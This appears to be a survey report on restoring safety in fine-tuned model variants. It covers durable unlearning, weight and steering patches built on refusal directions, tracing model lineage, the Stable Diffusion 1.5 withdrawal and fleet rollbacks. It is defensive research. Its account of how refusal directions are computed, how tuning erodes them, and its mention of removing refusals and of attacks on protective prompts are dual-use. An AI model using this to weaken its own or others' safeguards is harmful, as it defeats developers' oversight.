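The base model repaired with 256 safety examples looked perfectly safe before fine-tuning, but its variants were less safe than those of the original model. A developer who tested only the repaired base would have missed this. The larger set of safety examples helped in most cases, but not with a LoRA adapter trained on 100 examples.

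The results for full tuning probably exaggerate the danger, because an owner would surely notice the damage. Full tuning on 5,000 examples cut the released model's score on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to what guessing would score. The LoRA variant trained on the same examples still scored 65.3%, so its owner might well have deployed it.

### Making a fix last

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed a method, ILU, to make unlearning survive later tuning. While the model unlearns, ILU also keeps track of its error on an unrelated task, such as maths problems. It measures how steeply that error would change if someone slightly scaled the model's output, and training then minimises

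unlearning error + λ × (slope of the task error)²

where λ sets how much the slope matters. A steep slope means that a customer's training would pull hard on the weights, so the method looks for weights where the pull is weak. With ILU added to RMU, the score averaged 0.65 during tuning, a relapse of only about 9%. Maths problems alone were enough to protect against all six tasks, so a developer doesn't need to know what its customers will train.

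ILU also takes little compute for a whole fleet, because the developer applies it only once. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, ordinary unlearning took 15 minutes and ILU took 118. TAR, an older method that simulates later tuning during unlearning, was equally durable but took 7,442 minutes (about five days). Even that seems modest compared with retraining 2,000 adapters on a base whose fix won't last.

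ILU's protection is weaker when the customer's data covers the removed subject. After tuning on 60 examples of the removed material, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.54. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the one that has unlearned, so the new model's weights never contained the original knowledge. But in these experiments the new model needed as many training steps as the original model's first round of training, which would be very expensive for a large commercial model.

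A short repair at the end of the customer's training may be enough to restore refusals. Guo and colleagues found that the tuned models still recognised harmful requests internally, but that their last layers no longer turned this into a refusal. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. A provider could add this step to every rebuild, or add a ready-made safety patch afterwards, such as the one in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). Other flaws would need their own examples, since refusal training won't correct bad tax advice, for instance.

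## Correcting variants without retraining them

A developer can sometimes correct many variants without retraining them by adding the same *safety patch* to each, a small correction computed once from a sound version of the base model. This takes very little computation and doesn't require the customers' training examples. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) added their patch to a variant in less than a hundredth of a second. At that speed, patching 2,000 variants would take under 20 seconds, while retraining them would take thousands of GPU-hours.

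These patches work only if the variants still resemble their base model. All the variants started from the same weights, and tuning usually changes those only a little, so a correction computed from the base may also work in the variants. But tuning damages some variants far more than others, and the same patch has to work for all of them.

### The arithmetic of a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, describe a patch named RESTA that consists of one addition. They split the change made by fine-tuning into a useful part, T, which teaches the task, and a harmful part, which moves the weights away from safe behaviour. If W is the safe base, the variant is

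W + T − λS

S is the *safety vector*, a list with one number for every weight, which points towards safer behaviour. λ measures how much safety the tuning removed. The patch adds S back with a strength of γ, which gives

W + T − (λ − γ)S

If γ equals λ, only the useful part of the tuning remains. But λ differs between variants, and Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for all of them. If tuning removed 0.3S from one variant and 0.9S from another, adding 0.5S to each overcorrects the first by 0.2S and leaves the second 0.4S short.

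To find S, Bhardwaj and colleagues took the safe base model and subtracted a copy whose refusals they had weakened. Subtracting the model as it was before safety training would have isolated safety less precisely, because that training usually makes a model more helpful as well as safer.

They tested the patch on variants of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, each tuned on instructions in one of three languages, on code or on maths. The untuned model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of 550 harmful questions. The patch reduced the average rate from 33.6% to 13.2% for the five LoRA variants and from 22.2% to 4.7% for five fully fine-tuned variants. Even with the patch, the LoRA variant trained on code gave unsafe answers to 20.9% of the questions.

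These questions were a slightly easy test, because Bhardwaj and colleagues had used 100 of them to make S. On a separate set of questions, the LoRA variants improved from 18.2% to 5.9%. The patch lowered their accuracy on their own tasks by about 0.8 percentage points.

### Rank-one patches

A safety vector for fully fine-tuned variants is as large as the base model. *Safety Direction Adapter* reduces it to a rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest possible.

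Each layer of a model outputs a list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers ran the safe base on about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and recorded these arrows just before the model began to answer. For each layer, they averaged the arrows for each kind of prompt, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, v. The calculation took one or two minutes on a single V100 GPU.

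For a weight matrix W, the patch is

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Here λ is the strength of the patch, and vᵀW is a single row of numbers. For an input x, the patch adds λ times the part of the base's output, Wx, that points along v. If Wx extends 3 units along v and λ is 0.2, the patch adds 0.6 units in that direction.

The patch can be written as a rank-1 adapter with B = √λ v and A = √λ vᵀW. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, B and A together contain 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as a rank-16 adapter. An operator can attach or remove the patch with ordinary adapter software.

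### Steering while the model runs

SafetyLock, a patch by Zhu and colleagues, can *steer* a model, which means changing its internal signals as it generates text while leaving its weights unchanged. The patch acts on attention heads, the units within a layer that relate words to each other. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the researchers chose the 24 heads whose signals best distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. For each head, they computed the average difference between its signals for safe and unsafe answers. As a variant generates text, the software adds a fixed multiple of that difference to the head's output.

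The operator can change the strength at any time or switch the steering off. Because the addition is the same for every input, the operator can also store it permanently in the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. The variant then needs no special software.

In models that Zhu and colleagues had tuned on harmful data, SafetyLock cut the success rate of harmful requests from 54.24% to 0.03%. The share of ordinary requests that the models answered fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

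SafetyLock depends on the safety directions staying nearly the same during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues checked this at the most informative attention head and found almost no change. But they tuned all the variants themselves, as did Bhardwaj and colleagues, and customers' variants may be more diverse.

### An audit of public variants

*Safety Direction Adapter* tested patches on models that other people had published on Hugging Face. The main study covered 14 models from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Two were the developers' own chat models, and the researchers compared the other 12 with them. They chose the models partly for their good documentation, so the sample isn't random. It includes coding assistants, cybersecurity tools, and models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals.

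The researchers used 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts to score each model from 0 to 100 on safety, resistance to misuse for cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The overall score is the unweighted average of these four scores.

On average, the Llama models scored 4.2 points below their reference and the Qwen models 7.7 points below theirs. One Llama variant lost 14.3 points even though its maker had tuned it on a content-safety dataset, while another, built to assess cyber threats, scored 3.7 points above the reference. A Qwen variant tuned to call software functions lost only 0.9 points overall, although it had become 18.5 points safer and 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless requests.

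The largest loss in the Llama group, 15.5 points, came from the earlier Llama model that Meta used to make the chat version. That model never had the safety training that the patch is meant to restore, so it isn't really a damaged variant. Excluding it lowers the group's average loss from 4.2 points to about 2.6.

The researchers then computed one patch for each family and added it to every model. They also tested four variants of each of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the average change in points from tuning, then from the patch.

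| Group | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuning | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, tuning | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, patch | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuning | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 | −6.0 |
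| Llama-3.1-8B, patch | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, tuning | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, patch | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patch recovered about 55% of the overall loss in the small Llama models and 36% in the small Qwen models. Leaving out the Llama model without safety training lowers the average gain to about 1.8 points but raises the share recovered to about 70%.

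These percentages make the patch look more effective than it was, because most of the gains were not in the areas where the models had lost most. The small Qwen models had mainly become worse at accepting harmless requests, and the patch made this slightly worse. It raised their overall score by making them safer, which they had needed less. In the small Llama models, the patch did not improve general ability, which had declined most.

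The side effects were worse in the larger models. The Qwen3.5-27B variants became safer but refused many more harmless requests, so their overall score fell. Damage to general ability may also be harder to detect in the small models, since the Llama reference scored only 16.9 out of 100 on it and its variants' scores had little room to fall.

Averages also hide the models that the patch harmed. Three of the eight small Llama models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, and two of those had scored above the reference before the patch. An operator should therefore measure each variant before and after patching it.

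Comparing safety directions would not have identified these three in advance. The researchers measured how closely each model's direction for refusing matched the reference's, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The small Llama models ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, much wider than SafetyLock's assumption allows, but the model at 0.18 gained 6.5 points from the patch, while one at 0.98 lost 1.8.

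The choice of harmless prompts for computing the direction also mattered. The researchers first took them from benchmarks of needless refusals and general ability. When they used everyday instructions instead, the model that had lost 1.8 points gained 0.5 points.

They also compared the patch with RESTA and SafetyLock on the eight small Llama models. The table gives the average change in points.

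| Patch | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock made the models refuse far more harmless requests, probably because it applies its correction at the same strength whatever the user asks. The researchers used one fixed strength throughout, so a weaker one might have done better. RESTA and the rank-one patch tied overall. A provider might choose the rank-one patch if it is worried about dangerous answers, or RESTA if its customers complain about needless refusals.

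The safety gains are uncertain. Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. The researchers also recalculated the small Llama models' safety gain using one judge at a time, excluding two of those Llama models. The gain was 12.1 points with one judge and −0.1 with each of the others. The prompts used to compute the directions also came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar requests.

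### Adjusting a patch to each variant

If one strength doesn't suit every variant, the operator can tune the strength and reuse the rest. Wang, Kou and colleagues took this approach with SafeGene in June 2026. They trained an adapter that makes a weakened copy of the base behave like the safe original, then kept it only in the layers that responded most strongly to harmful requests. This adapter, BA, is the same for the whole model family. For each variant, a short training run on a few safety examples finds one number per layer, α, and the correction in that layer is

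α × BA

Every α starts at 1, which applies the patch unchanged. Training can raise an α where the variant needs a stronger correction or lower it where the patch interferes.

Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers in the five models to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, below the untuned models' 32.2%. The reduction ranged from 4.4 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Average accuracy on the tasks barely changed, but that average includes one variant with an unexplained gain of 5.9 points, and the other 19 lost about a quarter of a point on average.

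Adjusting α for each variant added little to the patch's effect. On one benchmark, the Qwen2.5-7B variants gave harmful answers 49.6% of the time. The patch reduced this to about 36.0% with every α fixed at 1, and to 34.6% with α adjusted. A provider that needs a quick fix could install the common patch on every variant and adjust α later.

Wang, Kou and colleagues recommend checking for needless refusals but did not measure them. Their main judge seems to have been strict. It marked about 43% of the Qwen2.5-7B variants' answers as harmful, while another AI judge marked only 80 of a sample of 2,400, or about 3%. With the patch, the second judge's count fell to 11, so the rate of harmful answers fell by both judges' measures.

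Severe damage may still require more training. Seth and colleagues tried a weight patch on the Llama-3.2-3B variant whose refusal rate had fallen to 13.6% after training on code. The patch took seconds to apply and raised the rate to 68.0%, still below the untuned model's 78.1%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard built in gave 89.0%, and an unlearning method that trained the finished variant further gave 99.1%. The owner could apply a patch to reduce the danger immediately while preparing one of these slower repairs.

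### Flaws the base always had

Restoring what tuning eroded is different from removing a flaw that was in the base all along. RESTA and SafeGene get their corrections by comparing a safe model with a weakened copy of itself. If the base gives bad tax advice, so does the copy, and the comparison won't reveal it. Let F be whatever in the weights causes the bad advice, and W₀ the rest of the base. Subtracting the copy from the base then gives

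(W₀ + F) − (W₀ + F − S) = S

F cancels out. The resulting patch may make a variant refuse more often than the base model did, but it does not correct the tax advice.

Seth and colleagues' lending assistant inherited its discriminatory reasoning from the base model. A weight patch raised the assistant's refusal rate on general harmful requests to 93.5%, above the base model's 91.5%. Anyone who checked only that score would have thought the assistant fully repaired, but 91.7% of its answers to the unfair-lending prompts were still discriminatory, barely fewer than before the patch. Adding steering reduced that to 83.3%, still worse than the base model's 66.7%.

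To remove a flaw that was in the original base, the developer needs a model without that flaw to copy from. In their tests on other variants, Seth and colleagues made such a model by giving the base extra safety training to improve its refusals, then used the difference between the improved and original versions as the patch. With the patch, a maths variant of Llama-3.1-8B refused 96.7% of harmful requests, against 80.3% for the untuned model, so a patch can pass on an improvement that the original base never had. Developers could use the same subtraction for other flaws, but adding a base fix to a tuned variant carries the same risk of interactions as putting an old adapter on a new base.

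*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that small patches can fix such flaws. The paper proposes that vendors send customers fixes between major releases, as software companies do. The patch is a learned prefix of 50 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that the software places before the user's words. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

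The vendor has a safer reference model answer a set of prompts. The vendor then trains the prefix so that the flawed model gives similar answers, and trains it further to make those answers more likely than the flawed model's own. The flawed model's weights stay frozen. The vendor needs only the text of the reference model's answers, so the reference can be another company's model if that company's terms allow this.

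The prefix reduced toxic language by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA adapter of rank 16 that was 200 times as large. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5%, compared with 24% for the adapter. Other prefixes reduced gender bias almost to the level of a specially trained reference model. But Arif and colleagues trained each prefix for one model, and a customer's tuning could change how the model responds to it, so the vendor would have to test a prefix on a sample of variants before sending it to everyone.

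Combining fixes was also difficult. On a set of challenging prompts, the toxicity prefix lowered the toxic rate from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with the gender-bias prefix returned the rate to 100%. Training one prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, resulted in a toxic rate of 58%. A vendor that finds a new flaw every few months would therefore need to retrain and retest the whole patch each time.

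Behaviour that an attacker has planted needs its own repair methods. *Safety Direction Adapter* names two for deployed models, Mudjacking and Patcher.

### Filters and instructions on the provider's servers

Providers can also correct hosted variants without changing the models. Every request and answer passes through the provider's servers, so it can check requests before they reach the model and answers before the user sees them. It can also add its own instructions to the start of each conversation. A single change of this kind applies to every hosted variant, including merged and fully fine-tuned ones, from the next request onwards, and the provider can reverse it just as quickly.

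Changing the system prompt can be useful in an emergency. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy this way before the rollback began. But instructions don't always help much. When Arif and colleagues told their flawed models to generate safe responses, toxicity hardly fell, and an instruction to be fair and unbiased had little effect on gender bias. Zhu and colleagues add that people can get around protective prompts and detectors with deliberate attacks.

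A filter can catch only what shows in the text. It might spot an answer that leaks a password or cites an applicant's religion as a reason to refuse a loan, but it would probably miss a wrong tax deadline, or a lending model that gives some groups lower scores without saying why. SafeTune, the software from Seth and colleagues, includes checks on both inputs and outputs. Seth and colleagues used a filter on the lending assistant's remaining bad answers but did not report how much it helped, so there is little evidence here about how well filters make up for a flawed variant.

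New instructions can cause faults of their own, because nobody has tested them with every variant. For example, a bank's variant may have learned to reply with only a complaint category. If a new instruction makes it add a warning, the bank's software may fail to read the reply. A provider could reduce this risk by testing the instruction on its most heavily used variants first.

Changes on the provider's servers do not affect copies that run elsewhere, such as weights that a customer has downloaded or an adapter on a phone. The developer can publish a patch for these, but each owner has to install it. Publishing can also be risky. *Safety Direction Adapter* warns that people could misuse the files to weaken safeguards, and describes a plan to release its own files in stages, with a review for possible misuse.

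## Finding every descendant of a flawed base

A developer can patch, retrain or withdraw only the variants it knows about. If it hosts the variants, it can usually list them, because its own servers ran the fine-tuning jobs. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download and tune them without telling the developer. The record of which model came from which, called the *lineage*, then depends on what people choose to write when they upload their variants.

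Any variant missing from the list stays exposed to the base's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that hostile prompts designed against a base worked better on its variants than those designed against unrelated models.

### Hosted records and public declarations

Microsoft's identifiers for variants include the dated base model, so Microsoft should be able to find the variants of a flawed version with a simple search. Variants of variants may take longer to trace, but the service should also have a record of each one's parent. These searches cover only the provider's own service. A provider that lets customers download the weights of their variants doesn't see what customers make from those weights, and it may not know that someone has trained a separate model on a variant's answers.

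On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's base in its *model card*, the page that describes the model. Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and that the site cannot verify the named base. Some models that name no base are base models themselves, so the number of undeclared variants is unknown.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models and people who use them. For both groups, the worst obstacles to tracing lineage were undocumented base models and records scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and academic papers. In addition, 36.0% of publishers and 24.2% of users said that repeated tuning, merging or compression obscured the intermediate steps in long chains.

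### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the declared links among 1.86 million Hugging Face models to draw family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised (their weights are stored less precisely to save memory). Only two, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. If IBM found a flaw and contacted only the owners of the 18 children, it could miss the other 128 descendants. Some chains elsewhere on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

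About a third of the models had no model card, though nearly all models with declared relatives had one. Any undeclared variants would be among the models with no declared relatives, where most of the cards are missing, and without a card an investigator has little to go on. The cards that exist also get less informative with each generation. A parent's card was about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggests software wrote them.

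A family tree can also miss models that share a flaw without descending from each other. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families because neither came from the other. If a flaw came from training data common to both, a search of one family would miss the affected models in the other.

The site has grown considerably since that study. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public models, including 1,145,805 created in 2025 and 632,358 created in the part of 2026 they covered. They generated a standard inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of the inventories listed any training datasets, so it is often hard to check whether a faulty dataset played a part, even for fairly popular models.

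Software can fill in some of the missing information. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to use a model's tags and configuration settings to guess how it was made. This raised the number of chains with a known method at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. The method matters for recovery because a developer can quantise a corrected base again without anyone's data, while a fine-tuned variant may need its owner's examples and tests. The program only labels links that someone has already declared, so it doesn't identify missing parents.

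Lineage records rarely include the applications that use a model. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of about 40,000 models and found 167,959 applications that load at least one. Even when a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. A developer could repeat the code search to find affected applications, but the search would miss private software.

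### What an adapter's file records

An adapter usually comes with the name of its base, because software needs the name to load the right model. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters, saves a file called `adapter_config.json` next to the weights. For a LoRA adapter, this file lists the rank, the matrices the adapter changes, and the name or location of the base. It also has a field for the base's *revision*, which identifies one exact saved version.

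People often leave the revision blank, and the software then normally loads the base's current version. Suppose a company trains an adapter in March and the base's developer uploads new weights under the same name in June. Anyone who loads the adapter in July gets the March adapter on the June base, a combination that perhaps nobody has tested. The blank field also makes it harder to work out which base the adapter was trained on. The location may not help either if it is a folder on the trainer's own computer.

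A full model's configuration file sometimes names its base too. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, and it lists Microsoft's DialoGPT-small as the base. But the file doesn't specify a revision, and anyone can edit such a file before uploading it.

### Testing a suspected parent

If the records are missing or doubtful, an investigator can look for evidence of descent in the models themselves. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published a test in January 2026 for whether one particular model descends from another. It starts by calculating the weights of a third model:

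M = P₀ + P − C

P and C are the weights of the suspected parent and child, and P₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. If the child came from the parent, P − C contains only what fine-tuning changed. Together, the behaviour of the child and M should then account for the parent's behaviour.

To check this, the researchers gave all three language models the same 300 questions and collected five answers to each question from each model. A small neural network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship was already known, combined the results for the child and M and scored how well the combination matched the parent's results.

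The test recognised 97% of true pairs in a family of Llama 3.1 models and wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs. In five other families of language models, it recognised 98% or 99% and wrongly matched 1% to 3%.

Those error rates are low enough for checking one suspected model but too high for searching a whole site. Suppose a site hosts a million models, including 1,000 undeclared descendants of a flawed base. At the rates for Llama, the test would find 970 of them but also flag about 20,000 unrelated models. The developer could shorten the search by first excluding models whose layer sizes differ from the base's, since the subtraction works only on matrices of the same shape.

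The test also needs the weights of both models and the parent's initial weights, which outsiders often don't have. Shang and colleagues could not get Meta's initial weights for Llama 3.1, so they used the released Llama as the starting point and tested for descendants of particular Llama variants. Outsiders could find descendants of Llama itself this way only if Meta supplied the initial weights.

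Distant relatives are harder to recognise. In families of image classifiers, a model typically scored 0.83 to 0.88 against its parent, 0.54 to 0.57 against its grandparent, and 0.39 to 0.45 against its great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. At that rate of decline, the test would probably not connect a base to a variant ten generations later, let alone 40.

The subtraction also fails for distilled models that have a different architecture from the parent. For these, Shang and colleagues trained a model with the parent's architecture to imitate the distilled model, then tested the imitation. They recognised 76% of the distilled image classifiers that had learned the parent's task fairly well, but only 36% of those that had learned it worst.

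### Reconstructing a whole tree

When a flaw enters partway down a chain, the developer also needs to know which models descend from the flawed one. For example, if an insurer's claims variant is faulty, the national variants built on it need correcting, but the style variant it came from does not.

Ogawa and colleagues published a method in November 2026 that works out the order without looking at the weights. It uses the probability that each model gives to the words of a known answer. Fine-tuning on a set of examples raises the probability of those answers, and later variants tend to keep some of the increase. To compare a model with a possible parent, the method measures the difference in average log-probability for each set of examples and calculates

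score = largest gain − the greater of (second-largest gain, largest loss)

A true parent should differ from its child by one gain, which comes from the child's own training. The table shows an invented example in which the insurer looks for the parent of its French variant.

| Possible parent | Gain on style data | Gain on claims data | Gain on French rules | Gain on German rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
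| General model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Style variant | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claims variant | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| German variant | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The claims variant scores highest because the French variant has learned only one thing more. Testing the pair in reverse would give −0.6, since the claims variant does worse on French rules. The method scores every pair in both directions and picks the tree with the highest total.

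Ogawa and colleagues tried this on 25 trees they had built, each with seven or nine models. The method found the right parent for 74% of models when it used the original training examples. It found 56% when it used similar examples that the models had not trained on, only a little better than the 51% from a simpler comparison of the models' outputs. For trees built on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest base they tried, it was right only 23% of the time without the training examples, compared with 33% for simply assuming that every variant came directly from the base.

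For openly published models, comparing the weights will probably work better. When Ogawa and colleagues linked models by the distance between their weights, they recovered every parent-child link in every tree. The distances don't show which model in a pair came first, but anyone who knows the original base can work outwards from it.

The probability method also relies on assumptions that rarely hold on a public site. In the main tests, the investigator knew the original base and every task used for tuning, and had every model in the tree. If the insurer had kept its claims variant private, the method would still have assigned each national variant a parent from the remaining models, but the wrong one. The method also assumes that all the models belong to one tree, so a developer would first need another way to find the models in that tree.

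### Models with several parents

A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Suppose someone averages two variants of the same base W, one with changes T₁ and the other with changes T₂. The result is

W + ½T₁ + ½T₂

If the flaw is in W, the merged model contains all of W and belongs on the list no matter which parent an investigator finds. If the flaw came from T₁, half of that change remains, so someone has to test whether the merged model still misbehaves.

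Ogawa and colleagues leave out merged models because their trees allow only one parent per model. Shang and colleagues include some in their Qwen sample but do not report separate results for them. Ajibode and colleagues warn that merging makes lineage reconstructed from declared links unreliable.

Merged models accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in 2025 in a sample of the most popular models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Laufer and colleagues think that if merging became much more common, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up connected in one network. A list of a base's relatives would then be too long to be useful unless it recorded which models descended from which.

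### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Removing a published base model may achieve little, as the case of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, the AI company Runway released the model in October 2022. Runway had developed it with a research group in Munich, using computing power from Stability AI. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset that indexes billions of images.

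In December 2023 Stanford researchers found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset LAION-5B. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says they mainly compared the images' digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse material, without viewing the images themselves. LAION, the nonprofit that ran the dataset, took it down immediately, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained on images from it, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months.

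Critics then asked the hosting sites why they still offered the model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator there. It disappeared from the site in late August 2024, but Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it and called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", an explanation that does not mention the abuse images.

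LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset at about the same time. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

Many of those models stayed available. IEEE Spectrum found Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives on Civitai, another model-sharing site. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. In November 2024, Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way for offenders to make such images.

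Copies also became popular on Hugging Face itself. Longpre and colleagues ranked models created there between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second, with 2.4% of the total, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" came fifth, with 1.1%. The original dates from 2022, so these are almost certainly new uploads of it. Together they had more downloads than the top model, DeepSeek-R1 (2.8%). Nobody seems to have published a newer count, so it is unclear how many copies and derivatives people still use in December 2026. Even a legal order to recall the model could not delete the files already on people's computers.

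Removing the original did not disable its adapters either. If an adapter's configuration file lists Runway's old page, the software can no longer fetch the base from there, but the user can point it to a copy. Names are therefore a poor way to track a withdrawn base. A better record would include a *hash* of the weights file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name, but a hash can't identify variants, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

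## Reverting a whole fleet of variants

Once an operator knows which variants descend from a flawed base, it can try to revert them together. When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, it had one model to restore. An operator with a fleet can roll back in four ways. It can switch off every adapter and serve the plain base, restore the old base and keep the current adapters, return each adapter to its own earlier version, or restore pairs of base and adapter that passed their tests together. These options leave customers with quite different models, and not all of the options remove the flaw.

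### Four rollbacks of the same fleet

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each running one variant. In March the provider updates its base model, and in June it discovers that the update introduced a flaw. By then, 600 customers have retrained their adapters on the March base, and another 250 have signed up since the update and trained only on that base. Those 850 variants run on flawed weights, while the remaining 150 still use the old base.

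| Action | 600 that moved | 250 that started on the March base | 150 that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off all adapters and serve the plain old base | Flaw gone, customisation lost | Flaw gone, customisation lost | Customisation lost for nothing |
| Put the old base under current adapters | Base flaw gone, pair untested | Base flaw gone, pair untested | No change |
| Restore each adapter's earlier version | Flaw remains, pair untested | No version from before the flaw | Recent improvements lost |
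| Restore stored pairs | Tested pair from before March | No pair to restore | No change |

Switching off the adapters is fastest, because the software only has to stop adding each adapter's correction. In this case the provider must also serve the old base, since the plain March base still has the flaw. Customers lose everything their tuning taught the model, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, most users got less accurate results without their personal adapters. Customers' software may also fail to read the plain model's answers. Switching off the adapters makes more sense when they are at fault, for example if a tuning service has weakened refusals across the fleet and the base still refuses properly.

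Putting the old base under the current adapters is nearly as fast if that base is already running. No customer loses an adapter, but 850 customers now run a combination that nobody has tested. Their adapters will probably lose some accuracy, as old adapters did when Xu and colleagues put them on newer bases, though there is less evidence about putting newer adapters on an older base. An adapter trained since March may also contain a correction for the March flaw, which would cause errors on the old base. Customers who moved in March by copying their adapter unchanged would get back exactly the pair they had in February.

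Restoring earlier adapters is the right response to a bad batch of tuning data, but here it would leave all 850 variants on the flawed base, and 600 of them would also get an adapter that doesn't match that base. The 250 newer customers may have several saved versions, but they made all of them on the March base.

Restoring stored pairs works best for the 600, who return to a combination that passed its tests but lose whatever they have taught their variants since March, such as a retailer's new returns policy. The 250 have no earlier good version to restore. The provider could serve them the old base without an adapter, test their current adapters on it, or retrain the adapters. Retraining is possible only if the customers still have their examples. At Xu and colleagues' estimate of four GPU-hours per adapter, it would take 1,000 GPU-hours, or ten hours on 100 GPUs. A sensible provider would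 therefore restore stored pairs for the 600, leave the 150 unchanged, and give the 250 a temporary model until it has retrained and tested their variants.

Fully fine-tuned variants can have a similar switch. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a decision model with 2 billion weights whose developers ship both the starting weights, W, and the trained ones, W + T. The deployed model is

W + λT

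and λ is normally 1. Setting it to 0 restores the starting weights exactly, and a value in between removes part of the tuning. This costs a second full copy of the weights. It would not rescue the 250, because their W is the flawed March base.

### Copies that the switch does not reach

Replacing the shared base has no effect on a merged variant, which holds its own copy of the March weights. Even a few merged variants could matter a lot, because operators have most reason to merge their busiest adapters. At the company that Jaiswal and colleagues studied, five adapters drew most of the requests to one base. If five such variants among the 850 were merged, replacing the base would correct the other 845, but most requests would still go to flawed variants. The operator has to replace each merged copy separately, with an older merged file or a new one made from the old base and the old adapter.

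Customers who have exported their weights can keep running them whatever the provider does. An offline phone keeps the flawed base until it reconnects, and it can revert only if it still has the old base or can download it again. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, so phones that miss updates may be on different versions when a rollback begins.

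### A stored list of tested pairs

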